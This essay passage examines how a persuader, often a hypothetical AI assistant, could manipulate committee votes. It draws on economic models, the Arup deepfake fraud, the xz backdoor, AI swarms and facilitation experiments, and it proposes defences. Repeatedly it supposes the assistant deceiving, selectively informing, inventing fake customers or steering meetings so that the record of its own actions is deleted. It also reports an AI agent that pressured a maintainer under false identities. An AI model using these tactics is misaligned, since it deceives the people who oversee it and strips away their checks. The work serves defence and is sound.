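In a larger committee, the sponsor may need to convince only one person to get a majority. Suppose five members have nested interests and chances of benefiting of 95%, 70%, 40%, 20% and 5%, and three votes are enough. The 95% member already supports the proposal, so the sponsor needs two more votes. It does better to show the report to the 70% member than to the 40% member, who holds the deciding vote. If the 70% member reads the report and tells the others that she supports the proposal, the 40%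 member's confidence that he will benefit rises to 57%, and he approves without reading it. With this approach the proposal passes 70% of the time, compared with 40% if the sponsor shows the report to the 40% member. Caillaud and Tirole call someone in the 70% member's position the "informational pivot", or key member. Guarding only the member with the deciding vote would therefore miss the person the sponsor most wants to persuade.

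### Keeping quiet about who has read the report

The sponsor can do better still by leaving members unsure whether anyone has read the report. When the engineer has a 60% chance of benefiting and the reviewer 40%, her endorsement after reading the report raises his chance to 67%, but he needs only 50% to approve. The assistant can therefore show her the report only half the time and ask both of them to approve unread the rest of the time. As long as the reviewer can't tell which has happened, he still sees a 50% chance of benefiting, which is just enough. The chance of approval rises from 60% to 80%.

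When the possible losses are large compared with the gains, a similar method can even win over two hard-core opponents. The sponsor approaches them in a random order and doesn't tell either whether she is first. Each thinks the other may already have read the report and liked it, so she thinks it is worth reading. Caillaud and Tirole compare this to a conference organizer who gets two famous speakers interested by telling each that the other will probably come.

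Members can sometimes defeat this secrecy by talking to each other. If both would reject the proposal based on what they know at the start, each has good reason to admit that she hasn't read the report, and they reject it together. But the engineer at 60% is already an ally who expects to gain from approval, so she has a reason not to tell the reviewer that she hasn't read the report. The company would be safer recording who opened it than relying on her to admit that she didn't.

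### Evidence that everyone sees

Showing everyone the evidence would prevent this kind of secrecy, but a persuader could still choose which evidence to produce. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) studies a politician who wants a proposal to pass and can design a test of it. All the voters see the result, know how the test works and draw the correct conclusions.

Their simplest example has three voters and a majority rule. The proposal will help one voter by 1.1 and hurt the other two by 1 each, and each voter is initially equally likely to be the winner. Every voter expects to lose 0.3, so all three would reject it. If they knew who the winner was, the two losers would reject it. But the politician can design a test that names one of the losers and reveals nothing more. The other two voters then each have a 50% chance of winning, so they expect to gain 0.05 each and vote in favor.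 The proposal therefore passes every time, and each voter loses 0.3 on average.

The test result is always true and everyone sees it, but it still hurts all the voters because it shows them just enough to form a majority against whoever lost. An AI assistant could do something similar to three department heads voting on how to divide the company's computing budget. It would only have to produce a careful, accurate study of why one department can't benefit.

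This test would fail under a unanimity rule, because the voter it identifies as a loser would vote no. No other test would work either, since the three voters' gains and losses always add up to −0.9 and so they can never all expect to gain.

Alonso and Câmara show that when the vote must be unanimous, the test never leaves voters worse off on average than deciding without it. Under simple majority rule, the test never makes a majority better off and can make a majority worse off. This can happen even when all the voters would agree if they knew the facts.

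Requiring unanimity can also force the persuader to reveal more. Suppose 30% of proposed changes are good, and three members want the good ones but need to be 40%, 50% and 75% sure that a change is good before approving it. Under majority rule, the persuader has to satisfy the 50% member. Out of every 100 changes, its best test passes all 30 good ones and 30 bad ones, so half of those that pass are good. Under unanimity, it has to satisfy the 75% member, so the test can pass only 10 bad changes along with the 30 good ones.

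Here a stricter rule stops two thirds of the bad changes and blocks no good ones. This is a much better result than in the earlier calculations for second approvals, where each extra approver also blocked some good changes by mistake. Alonso and Câmara's voters never make such mistakes, so the benefit in practice is presumably smaller.

The number of votes required matters more than the size of the committee. *The comparative statics of persuasion* (2022) finds that, under certain conditions, a persuader limited to public evidence reveals more when the required number of votes rises, and less when the committee grows but the required number stays the same. If a company enlarges a committee from five to nine but still requires only three votes, the persuader can win approval with weaker evidence, because it needs to convince three of nine people instead of three of five.

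### A different message for each member

An AI system that talks to every member privately can do more than one that only publishes a test. *Pivotal persuasion* (Chan, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) finds that, under majority rule, persuaders who can send private messages get their way more often than those who can't. An earlier draft by three of them, *Discriminatory Persuasion* (Chan, Li and Wang, 2015), works through a case with three voters.

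Suppose a proposal is equally likely to be good or bad and needs two votes from three voters, who must be 60%, 80% and 90% sure that it is good. If the evidence is public, it has to be strong enough to convince the 80% voter, which is stronger than the 60% voter needs. By the draft's formulas, a bad proposal then passes 25% of the time. If the messages are private, the persuader can give the 60% voter weaker evidence, which makes it possible to sometimes get the second vote from the 90% voter. A bad proposal then passes about 31% of the time.

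In one respect the danger is greater than this case suggests, because the draft allows only messages that become stronger evidence as more members receive a "yes". Chan, Li and Wang show that without that restriction, the persuader can win almost every time. The persuader tells nearly everyone to approve on nearly every occasion, whether the proposal is good or bad, and only rarely sends honest evidence. A member's vote would change the outcome only on those rare honest occasions, so a member who considers when her vote matters may as well approve.

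*Persuading Strategic Voters* (Kerman, Herings and Karos, 2020) considers strategies that make it sensible for members to vote for what they believe. Unless the rule is unanimity, the best of these for the persuader is one in which no single vote ever decides the outcome. In the 2019 version of Chan and colleagues' model, each member has something to lose personally by voting yes. The persuader then can't be certain of winning if no member, deciding alone, would have approved without persuasion. This suggests that making members answer by name for their yes votes might help even when the vote isn't close.

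*Persuading Voters in District-based Elections* (2020) gives an example with seven voters in which a persuader who sends private messages always wins and one who sends public messages never can. But Wang (2015), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Multiple Receivers*, finds that private messages never help the persuader and may hurt it. Chan, Li and Wang explain that her persuader sends each voter an independent message, while theirs coordinates the messages so that enough people vote yes at the same time. This coordination would be difficult for several lobbyists working separately, but much easier for a single AI system that talks to the whole committee.

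In the three-voter case, the benefit of private messages disappears if members freely tell one another what they heard. It also disappears if approval must be unanimous, because only one combination of votes can then approve the proposal.

### Majority or unanimity

So far, unanimity looks better than majority rule, but *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) makes a well-known argument against it. The paper shows that unanimous juries may convict an innocent defendant quite often, and that larger juries may do so more often.

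Under a unanimity rule, a juror's vote to convict changes the outcome only if all the other jurors also vote to convict. If they do, they have presumably seen signs of guilt. A juror with doubts of her own may therefore conclude that the others are probably right and vote to convict. When all the jurors reason this way, their votes no longer show what each of them saw.

The same can happen with eleven committee members who each have a 70% chance of judging a proposal correctly. This calculation assumes that good and bad proposals are equally common, that members care equally about both kinds of mistake, and that there is no persuader.

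| Rule and behavior | Bad proposal passes | Good proposal blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 8% | 8% |
| Unanimity, each member votes on her own judgment | Almost never | 98% |
| Unanimity, each member allows for what the others' votes imply | 21% | 48% |

In the last row, a member who thinks the proposal is bad still votes for it about 81% of the time. With three members instead of eleven, bad proposals would pass only 14% of the time, so the larger committee is worse at stopping them.

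Other researchers have defended unanimity. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds two features of real juries, mistrials and discussion, to the model. It gives conditions under which jurors do best by voting honestly and unanimity performs better than any other rule. In a laboratory experiment published in 2000, Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey found that people under unanimity did often vote to convict against their own evidence, but their groups still made fewer wrongful convictions than under majority rule. Feddersen remained skeptical, telling Chen (2002) in *Judging the Jury Vote* that unanimity doesn't seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought.

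Unanimity or something close to it seems better for a change like removing the log, where it is safe to leave things as they are, provided members discuss the proposal. The warning about juries is most relevant when members vote without discussion and each assumes that the others know more. For everyday decisions, a majority may be good enough, because it matters more there that unanimity blocks good proposals.

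Requiring unanimity doesn't stop persuasion cascades, in which one persuaded member goes on to persuade the others. When an engineer and a reviewer both had a veto, an AI assistant still got its way 60% of the time by convincing only one of them.

### What changes when the persuader is a deceptive AI

Caillaud and Tirole assume that the report is truthful, so a member who reads it learns whether the proposal is good for her. A deceptive AI system could write a misleading report, which makes reading it a weaker defense. Suppose the assistant can fool the engineer into supporting half of the changes that are bad for her. She then supports 80% of changes instead of 60%, and a reviewer who trusts her approves every change she supports. If he knew how often the assistant fooled her, he would be only 50% confident in the changes she supports, and any further deception would make him stop following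 her. Deception therefore helps the assistant most when members don't expect it. Earlier experiments suggest that they often wouldn't expect it, since listeners were poor at noticing which of an AI system's claims were false.

In Alonso and Câmara's model, a politician designs a test and has to publish the result. An AI assistant could run twenty tests and report only the one that came out well. Voters who suspected this would give the result less weight, so a persuader that can't prove it has reported everything does worse than the politician with wary voters, though better with trusting ones.

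Assuming that members are rational can make a committee look more or less vulnerable than it is. Caillaud and Tirole's reviewer ignores an enthusiast's support and works out exactly how much weight to give a moderate's. A real reviewer might be impressed by the enthusiast, or might not wonder why the assistant showed the report only to someone else. Both mistakes help the persuader. But real people can also be stubborn or dislike taking advice from a machine, and then even good evidence may not move them. The reasoning that undermines unanimous juries also requires members to think hard about what the others' votes imply, so a committee whose members simply vote on what they believe would avoid that problem.

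In the model, making the report easier to read never hurts the sponsor, so an honest sponsor has no reason to give a committee more to read than it needs. If the effort of reading were 0.45 instead of 0.1 for the engineer and the reviewer, neither would read, the reviewer would refuse, and the change would fail every time. In practice, a reviewer with forty requests waiting may approve what he can't read, and then long reports help the persuader. An AI assistant can also offer a short summary, which is quick to read but lets the assistant decide what the reader sees. A company can get closer to the model by automatically refusing any proposal that nobody has examined.

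The models also assume that the sponsor knows roughly how sympathetic each member is, which Caillaud and Tirole's sponsor needs to know to pick the right person to convince. A human lobbyist has to guess, but an AI assistant that has worked with the staff for months may know fairly well, so in this respect it is probably close to the theory's ideal persuader.

### Defenses that follow from the models

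Judging by the models, it is better to choose committee members whose interests differ. When the engineer's and the reviewer's interests are unrelated, her support doesn't sway him, so the persuader has to convince him separately. But members who always want opposite things would approve nothing. The aim is to have members who need different things from the same change. For the log, they could be someone responsible for speed, someone who investigates incidents and someone who answers to customers.

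Each member should also examine the evidence for herself. In the nested case, if the reviewer reads the report, the chance of approval falls from 60% to 40%, and every approval this prevents would have hurt him. The extra reading lowers his payoff by 0.1, which is less than the harm he avoids. But in a large committee, asking everyone to read everything wastes time when members have the same interests and the report is honest. A company could require full reading only for its short list of dangerous actions. As with second approvals, committee members should give separate verdicts and use evidence that the assistant didn't supply.

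The persuader should have to show all members the same evidence and let them compare what they have heard. This removes the advantage of coordinated private messages, and it lets the reviewer see a report that the assistant would rather show only to the engineer. But in Caillaud and Tirole's model, members never benefit from cutting off the sponsor's contact with one of them altogether if they are equally sympathetic to the proposal or if gains are larger than losses, because the sponsor's evidence is truthful and useful. The case for limiting private contact therefore depends on the possibility of deception.

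Even if everyone sees the same evidence, the persuader can still choose a test that splits the committee, as the politician did with the three voters. Alonso and Câmara point out that voters could do better by promising to reject any proposal that hasn't had a fully informative test. But they would be tempted to break that promise, since a majority may want to approve a proposal after a very informative test, and the minority would find it hard to prove that the test wasn't fully informative. Requiring more votes for approval is easier to enforce, because anyone can count them. Another option is to let someone other than the sponsor, such as the security reviewer, design the test.

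## False colleagues, AI facilitators and shared AI advisers

Committee members who compare notes and examine the evidence for themselves are harder to win over, as long as they are real people with their own opinions. AI can undermine both conditions. A persuader can use it to invent colleagues who agree with a request. Staff may invite an AI system to summarize or lead a meeting's discussion, and even if they don't, every member may have asked the same system for advice beforehand.

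### A video call full of fakes

In January 2024, a finance employee at the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong received an email that seemed to come from the chief financial officer in Britain. It invited him to a group video call about confidential transactions. Dezeen, citing CNN, reports that he was suspicious at first but felt reassured because the other people on the call looked and sounded like colleagues he knew. He made 15 transfers totaling about HK$200 million (US$25 million), and discovered the fraud when he raised the matter with headquarters.

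Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reports that, according to police, everyone on the call except the victim was an impersonation. The fraudsters had made the fakes from video and audio that anyone could find online. The fakes couldn't hold a conversation. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator, explains that the fraudsters played a recording, ended the meeting on some pretext and sent the rest of their instructions by instant message.

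An employee with doubts ought to talk to colleagues, and the Arup employee seemed to be doing that on the call. None of the several colleagues he saw seemed to see a problem. Asch's participants found it much easier to resist a group when one person in the room disagreed with it, but nobody on the Arup call was going to disagree, because the fraudsters controlled all the other participants.

A rough calculation shows how little the extra faces should have counted. Suppose the employee began with a 30% suspicion of fraud, and each of five real colleagues had an even chance of noticing a fraud. If none of them objected, his suspicion could reasonably fall to about 1%. But suppose there is a 20% chance that a fraudster would fabricate the whole meeting, in which case nobody would object. His suspicion should then fall only to about 9%, and no number of additional faces could bring it below about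 8%, because all of them might be fake. A common cause limits the value of second approvals in much the same way.

One call to the real chief financial officer, at a number from the company directory, is a better check than any number of faces. If fraudsters can intercept one such call in fifty, a confirmation lowers the estimated probability of fraud from 30% to below 1%, with no need for anyone else's opinion.

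It is hard to say how common these frauds are. Hong Kong's police counted only three cases involving deepfakes between the start of 2023 and the end of May 2024, and one of those involved loan applications rather than a video call. Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, thinks such frauds happen more often than people realize. In the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025), he calls the Arup case "technology-enhanced social engineering" because the fraudsters deceived people without breaking into the firm's systems. Fortune (2024) mentions an earlier case in which an executive at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance said scammers had made a "hologram" of him to reach project teams. The police count and Greig's view could both be right, because companies have good reasons not to publicize such losses.

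### Strangers who seemed to agree

The Arup employee knew the people he thought he was seeing, but volunteers who maintain free software often deal with people they know only as names on a mailing list. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements to Lasse Collin, who maintained xz Utils, a compression program that many Linux systems include.

The next spring, other people started to complain. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) lists seven emails in two months, five from "Jigar Kumar" and two from "Dennis Ens". Kumar first complained that the project took too long to accept contributions, although Collin had already accepted four of Jia Tan's. Collin apologized for being slow, and later explained that he had long-term mental health problems and that xz was an unpaid hobby. Ens replied that he was sorry to hear it but "the community desires more",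 and suggested handing part of the work to someone else. A week later, Collin wrote that Jia Tan was practically a co-maintainer already.

By the end of that year, Jia Tan could change the software directly. In February 2024 the person or people using that name added a hidden way into the computers that ran it. Someone using another unknown name then urged the makers of Debian, a widely used version of Linux, to adopt the altered version. A developer named Andres Freund discovered the problem in March, before it had spread to most systems. The complainers' email addresses had never appeared anywhere else online, and the timeline concludes that the complainers were probably fake identities created to push Collin into giving up control.

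Nothing in the timeline suggests that the attacker used AI, and two invented complainers were enough to put pressure on Collin. Their emails contained some truth, since Collin agreed that he was short of time. Their request also seemed sensible, because a project that depends on one exhausted volunteer should have a second maintainer, for the same reasons that the engineer's company should have a second approver. The attacker exploited the lack of a second maintainer by taking that role.

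A similar approach to a better-staffed organization failed. *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering* (Ginn and Arasaratnam, 2024) describes a suspicious series of emails to the Cross Project Council of the OpenJS Foundation, which supports software that billions of websites use. The Record reports that the foundation had security policies in place and gave none of the senders privileged access. A group with written rules is probably harder to wear down than one tired person, but the two cases aren't a fair test of that, because these senders had apparently written some emails, while Jia Tan had spent months doing real work.

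In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported that an AI agent had used false identities to pressure a real maintainer, who refused. One person without a committee can therefore resist this kind of pressure from an AI agent. But a single refusal is little evidence of how many other maintainers would have refused, or of what would have happened after two years of patient help instead of a short campaign.

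### Crowds that don't exist

Two names were enough against Collin, but an AI system could supply thousands. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) defines a swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories and pursue a shared goal while varying their tone. The agents also adapt to how people respond, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms.

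The article covers both documented events and possible future ones, and distinguishes between them. The documented events include deepfakes in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and laboratory experiments in which language models changed firmly held beliefs. A pro-Kremlin network called "Pravda" copies articles across hundreds of sites that few people visit, apparently so that AI developers will collect them as training data. Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake Twitter accounts in 2016, but 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

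Schroeder and colleagues worry most about synthetic consensus, which is still a projection. One operator could plant the same story in communities that otherwise disagree, written in each community's style, and have the agents approve one another's posts. People would see apparently unrelated groups reaching the same conclusion and treat that as evidence. The article describes these harms as conditional on how platforms rank posts and on whether people move to smaller groups and sources they trust. It reports no case of such a swarm changing the result of a vote.

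Elections matter to a company even if the projection doesn't come true. Suppose the engineer's committee asks what customers think of the slow service. An assistant trying to get the log removed could post complaints from forty invented customers. Committee members might count these as forty opinions, even if they would never let the assistant vote.

Exposing the fakes doesn't fully repair the damage. Schroeder and colleagues point out that some manipulators may welcome exposure, because people who learn that many voices are false begin to distrust real ones, and anyone can then dismiss an opponent as a bot. A maintainer who concluded from the xz backdoor that every impatient user is an attacker would soon lose real users.

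### Knowing who is speaking

The obvious defense against invented colleagues is to check who they are. Hong Kong's police suggest asking a caller to turn their head, testing them with questions only the real person could answer, and telephoning to confirm any request for money. The head-turning test will probably become less reliable as deepfakes improve. After the fraud, Greig made a live deepfake of himself in about 45 minutes with free software. He didn't find the result very convincing, but he was a beginner working alone.

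Calling back on a known number should keep working longer because it doesn't require anyone to spot a flaw in the fake. The employee uses a number known before the suspicious request, so the fraudster would have to control that line too. Calling a number given in the email is worthless because the fraudster can supply it. As with the rule for consulting colleagues, the payment or deployment software should require the call for every action on the company's short list.

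Verification is harder among strangers. Schroeder and colleagues favor cryptographic proof of identity but warn that "proof-of-human" is no cure-all. Millions of people lack identity documents, criminals can hijack verified accounts, and dissidents and whistleblowers may depend on anonymity for their safety. Schroeder's group suggests letting people prove that they are real without revealing who they are. That would have made Kumar and Ens harder to invent, but it wouldn't have stopped a patient human attacker from operating as Jia Tan.

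A volunteer project could also stop treating the number of complaints as a reason to hand over control. Collin could have looked for a second maintainer among people other developers had met, no matter how many emails recommended someone else.

Verified identity also has a more basic limit, because it shows who is speaking but not where their opinion came from. The engineer who wants the log removed is a real employee using her own account. If the assistant convinced her that afternoon, a callback will only confirm that she really wants it removed.

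### What happens when AI agents join a group

Some groups include AI systems openly. AI agents can shift a group's conventions just by taking part, and *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* shows how this depends on the number of agents. In each of the experiment's 40 rounds, participants worked in random pairs. Both members of a pair described the same abstract shape in writing, then saw each other's descriptions and a score for how similar these were. Over time, people in such groups tend to settle on a common description.

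The researchers varied the share of AI agents and measured how similar the final descriptions were, with higher scores meaning stronger agreement:

| AI agents' share of the group | Strength of agreement | Who moved further toward the other side |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.695 | Not applicable |
| 12.5% | about 0.75 | Agents, though this could be chance |
| 33.3% | 0.534 | Humans |
| 50% | about 0.59 | Humans |
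| 75% | 0.725 | Humans |

A few agents helped the humans agree. Larger minorities of agents made agreement harder, and a large majority restored it, but the agents then determined what the group agreed on. The two kinds of agreement looked nearly equal in strength but differed in content. Groups led by humans used words like "rabbit" and "sit", while groups led by agents listed triangles and squares. Measuring only whether a group reached consensus would not have revealed this difference.

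The agents contributed 60.7% of the final vocabulary, though they made up only a third of the group. They all ran on the same model, so their descriptions resembled one another from the start, while the humans' varied. The agents also changed their wording less as the rounds went on. Humans at first avoided expressions they thought came from an AI, but adopted them as they became the group's norm.

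When the researchers told the agents to be more stubborn, the group agreed less, but the agents had more influence on what it agreed on. When the agents were more accommodating, the group agreed about as much, and the agents had less influence on what it agreed on. A weaker model disrupted and influenced the group less.

The participants were agreeing on something that didn't matter. No description of the shape was correct, and they had every reason to copy their partners. A reviewer who cares about the log has something to lose by going along. Still, meetings also need names for things, and a proposal to "remove slow logging" starts with an advantage over one to "delete the record of what the assistant does". If three AI systems help draft the agenda, people may adopt the first name before anyone has argued for it.

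### Facilitators that people like

AI systems more often join meetings as facilitators, which guide the discussion without voting. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested them in two experiments with 879 people and a real donation budget of $7,200. Groups of three considered three charities at a time. Each person privately divided a budget among the charities, discussed it with the group by text for five minutes, and then divided it again. Groups that agreed more closely had more influence over the real donation.

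The first experiment compared three models given the same short instructions. The second compared having no facilitator with two styles of facilitation, one based on summaries and the other on correcting common failures of discussion. Facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement in either experiment. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, mostly because they felt that it included everyone, although the transcripts showed that participation was no more equal.

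The facilitators shifted some charities' shares of the money by up to 5.5 percentage points, even though the overall level of agreement stayed the same. Participants also reported more trust in the process under the conditions in which the facilitators were steering the outcome.

The analysis of this steering was exploratory, so another experiment should replicate it before anyone relies on the exact size of the effect. The effect was also fairly small, at 5.5 points, or about $55 of a $1,000 budget. But the facilitators' instructions, as described in the paper, were to help the group, not to favor a charity. A facilitator with its own aim could presumably steer the group more. Participants would also still view it favorably, since their satisfaction evidently didn't depend on its neutrality.

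### When facilitation improves the decision

Better evidence that facilitators can help comes from "hidden profile" tasks, in which each group member knows different facts and the group can find the best option only by combining them. The engineer's team faced such a task when only one member knew that the log was the sole record.

Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, put 1,475 people into 281 groups and had five members of each choose a city for a sporting event. Some groups had no help, some saw one message encouraging them to share what they knew, some had a human facilitator and some had GPT-4o as a facilitator. The AI facilitator wrote every 90 seconds and when someone addressed it. It got the least active members to participate more, and groups shared more information, but neither kind of facilitator significantly improved the final choice.

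In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 414 people in groups of three chose among three job candidates. Some groups had GPT-5 as a facilitator. It could summarize the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too fast, and it intervened only when it rated one of these as likely to help. Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) unanimously chose the best candidate. When GPT-5 wrote to the whole group, 26 of 46 did (56.5%), and the result was the same when it wrote to each member privately.

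The experiments differed in model, group size and style of facilitation, and any of these could explain the gap. The difference in tasks seems at least as important. In the city task, everyone's information favored the same wrong city, whereas in the hiring task each person's information pointed to a different candidate, so the members had a reason to question one another from the start. If this explains the gap, a facilitator helps least when a persuader has already led the whole team to the same mistaken view.

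The improvement in hiring may also be smaller than it looks. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate, and facilitated groups were much more likely to agree unanimously on a candidate, whether right or wrong. Some of the gain could come from persuading a holdout to join two colleagues who were already right. In another group, the same persuasion could lead a correct dissenter to adopt the majority's mistake.

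Arguing for an alternative is supposed to prevent that. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI devil's advocate in 12 groups of four. In each group, three "seniors" could decide whether the "junior" got a bonus, which gave the junior a reason to keep quiet. GPT-4o produced a counterargument after about every eight messages. On a seven-point scale, satisfaction with the process rose from 5.10 to 5.55 and satisfaction with the outcome from 5.31 to 5.89. Participants' sense that they could speak safely didn't change significantly, and juniors still felt much less safe than seniors.

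One advantage of using an AI in this role is that the seniors' dislike won't deter it. But the experiment had only 48 participants and measured how they felt rather than how well they decided. The charity experiments suggest that how people feel isn't a reliable sign of how well they decide.

### The power to help and the power to steer

A manipulator could also use the interventions that helped the hiring groups. If the assistant facilitated the meeting about its own log, its summary could leave out the security reviewer's remark that no other record exists. It could also prompt the quiet member who cares most about speed, and play devil's advocate only when the group leans toward keeping the log. Each of these would look like good facilitation to the people in the meeting. Any facilitator capable of helping a group could also do some of this, so the group can't get the benefit without accepting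 some of the risk.

A company can reduce the risk by using a separate AI system as facilitator, one with no access to the proposal and no stake in it. This rules out the assistant whose log is under discussion. The facilitators in both hidden-profile experiments had no facts about the options beyond what participants wrote, so they could manage the discussion but had no information about which answer they were helping. Such a facilitator might still sway a group by accident.

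The hiring experiment also supports keeping facilitation public. Groups made the same number of correct decisions whether the facilitator's messages were private or public. But groups with a public facilitator revealed significantly more of their private information about the best candidate than groups with no facilitator, while groups with a private one did not. Participants also rated the public version as easier to use. The mathematical models of committees showed how much a persuader can gain by telling each member something different. On this evidence, a company can remove that danger by banning private messages from its facilitator, and lose little or nothing by doing so.

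### One adviser for everyone

A committee can ban AI systems from its meetings and still lose its independence if each member consults the same model beforehand. This can happen even if the members don't speak to one another or know that their colleagues consulted it too. If the model gives them all the same bad reason, they will arrive with the same mistaken view and treat their agreement as evidence that it is right.

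Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, describe how "correlation neglect" makes this worse. People treat sources that share an origin as independent, and so become too confident. If three colleagues each ask the assistant about removing the log, then tell the engineer that they have looked into it and it seems fine, she mistakes the assistant's one opinion for three independent ones.

A good shared adviser can make every member of a group more accurate but improve the group's decisions only a little. Suppose five people vote by majority, and each is right 70% of the time without help. An adviser is right 85% of the time, and each person follows it 80% of the time and otherwise decides alone. The table compares different ways of getting advice.

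| Advice | Each member is right | The majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 84% |
| One adviser for all five | 82% | 85% |
| Five advisers, half of each one's mistakes common to all | 82% | 91% |
| Five advisers with unrelated mistakes | 82% | 96% |

With one shared adviser, each member's accuracy improves by 12 percentage points and the committee's by about one. But when the adviser is wrong, the majority is right only 2% of the time, compared with 84% if nobody had consulted it. Someone with influence over the adviser who wanted to mislead the committee on one question would need to mislead only the adviser. The members would have no reason to be suspicious, because the advice on everything else would still be good.

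The figures are invented, and the experiments give only indirect evidence about how closely users of real advisers converge. The agents in the shape-describing experiment started out more alike than the humans did, as expected of copies of the same model. In the drone experiment, shared wrong guidance misled most of the simulated majorities. Neither experiment shows what happens when colleagues consult the same model about a decision they know well.

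Some evidence points the other way. Lee and colleagues, who ran the devil's advocate experiment, cite research in which heavy exposure to AI ideas made a group's ideas more diverse, though it didn't make individuals more creative. Enríquez and colleagues cite findings that sycophancy in language models amplifies extreme views. If the engineer and the security reviewer each ask a flattering adviser about the log, they may end up disagreeing more, but neither would have learned anything from the advice.

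*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on consulting an AI privately before a group discussion. In the study, 1,173 Americans discussed a public policy in groups of three. Before the discussion, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot instructed to stay neutral and help them examine their own views. Others wrote answers to similar questions alone, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

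The groups that had used the chatbot had somewhat better discussions, scoring about 0.3 standard deviations higher. They justified their arguments more fully and treated objections with more respect, and the benefit was largest in groups whose members disagreed. The same model powered the chatbot and scored the discussions, which is a reason for some caution, though Li and colleagues checked its scores against another model and human readers. So a shared adviser can improve a discussion if it asks questions instead of supplying answers.

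But using the chatbot also affected when people changed their opinions. Those who had used it shifted after their private conversation with it, while people in the other two conditions shifted after the group discussion. Li and colleagues didn't report this as convergence, and their chatbot wasn't trying to persuade anyone. An adviser that was trying to persuade people would have influenced them before any colleague could object.

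### Keeping the members' judgments apart

One remedy is to give members different models. In the table, this raises the committee's accuracy from 85% to 96% if the models' mistakes are unrelated. That assumption is optimistic, because developers train their models on much of the same text. Enríquez and colleagues cite studies that found a bias toward Western cultural values in language models, which buying from a second supplier may not remove. If the models share half their mistakes, accuracy still rises to 91%. Different models protect best against a fault or hidden aim in one of them, and much less against a misleading document that the assistant has written and all five models read.

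An easier remedy is for members to record a judgment before they consult any AI system. The committee can then delay any decision on which the majority has changed, as with votes before and after a meeting. With the figures above, this catches about 82% of the cases in which the shared adviser is wrong. It also delays about 16% of those in which the adviser is right, because good advice sometimes corrects a mistaken majority. That is too much delay for everyday decisions but seems reasonable for the short list of dangerous ones. In the lie-detection experiments, people who had recorded a judgment first gained less from the discussion that followed, so committee members who do the same may also gain less from good advice.

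This remedy requires members to know enough to form a view without help. If the reviewer has relied on the assistant for a year to tell him what the logs are for, even his first judgment may be based on what the assistant told him.

The third possibility is to keep AI out of some stages. Enríquez and colleagues favor AI in public discussion but want language models kept "at arm's length" from formal democratic decisions. If a company lets everyone consult the assistant before a final human-only meeting, that meeting may protect less than it appears to, because Li and colleagues' results suggest that the members' opinions may already have moved by then. It would be safer to put the human-only stage first.

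It is easier to have just one member who never consults the shared adviser, but this does little unless that member has a veto. When the adviser is wrong, having one such member in a group of five raises the majority's chance of being right from 2% to only 7%. But if all five must approve a change, having that member lowers the chance that a bad one passes from 47% to 16%. The member needs records that the adviser hasn't summarized, and a job that he can do without the adviser. That may be hardest to arrange at a company that develops AI, where staff use its models for much of their own work.

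## Professional duties and limits on private contact

A committee member who never consults the shared adviser is following a rule about whom he may listen to. Judges, jurors and auditors have long worked under such rules. A member bound by a professional rule has to follow it even if a persuader convinces him, so convincing him may not change the decision.

The philosopher Joseph Raz explained in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975) how this can be reasonable. In his example, a friend offers Ann an investment that she must accept or decline by midnight. She declines because she is too tired after a long day to trust her judgment, without claiming that the investment is bad. Raz calls her tiredness an "exclusionary reason", a reason not to act on certain other reasons, however good they look. With a professional rule, someone has decided in advance which reasons to exclude.

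Under such a rule, the engineer wouldn't have to find a flaw in the assistant's argument. She could tell it that it may well be right about the log, but that she still can't approve the change that evening. Unless the deployment software enforces the rule, though, it works only if she chooses to follow it or expects to be penalized for breaking it.

### Which routes the rules close

The American Bar Association's model code for judges forbids private communication with a judge about a pending case, including by law teachers and other outsiders, with narrow exceptions. According to the Judicial Conduct Reporter (2003), the ban keeps one party from having greater access to the judge and ensures that she rules only on what is in the record. If private information reaches her, she must promptly tell the parties and let them respond. The National Center for State Courts' *Ex Parte Communications*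 describes a New York judge who heard from two people that a defendant had violated a protection order. He repeated this as fact in court without telling anyone where he had heard it, and the state's judicial conduct commission publicly admonished him.

A lawyer can still put any argument to the judge, as long as the other side can answer it. Nobody could answer the assistant during its afternoon with the engineer. But a company can't simply copy the courts. Courts also forbid judges to investigate facts themselves, which works because two opposing parties have good reasons to find them. At the engineer's company, no one has the job of arguing for the log, so the company would have to appoint someone.

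Other professional rules close other routes:

| Rule | Influence it limits | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on private contact | Arguments that nobody can answer | Persuasion in open session |
| Isolation of jurors | News, relatives and online searches | Whatever the lawyers present |
| Recusal (stepping aside from a case) | Personal stakes and loyalties | Stakes that nobody notices |
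| Rotation of auditors | Trust and favors built up over years | An argument that works on a newcomer |
| Required second opinion | Reliance on one expert | A case that convinces both experts |
| Waiting period | Urgency, fatigue and passing moods | An argument that still convinces days later |

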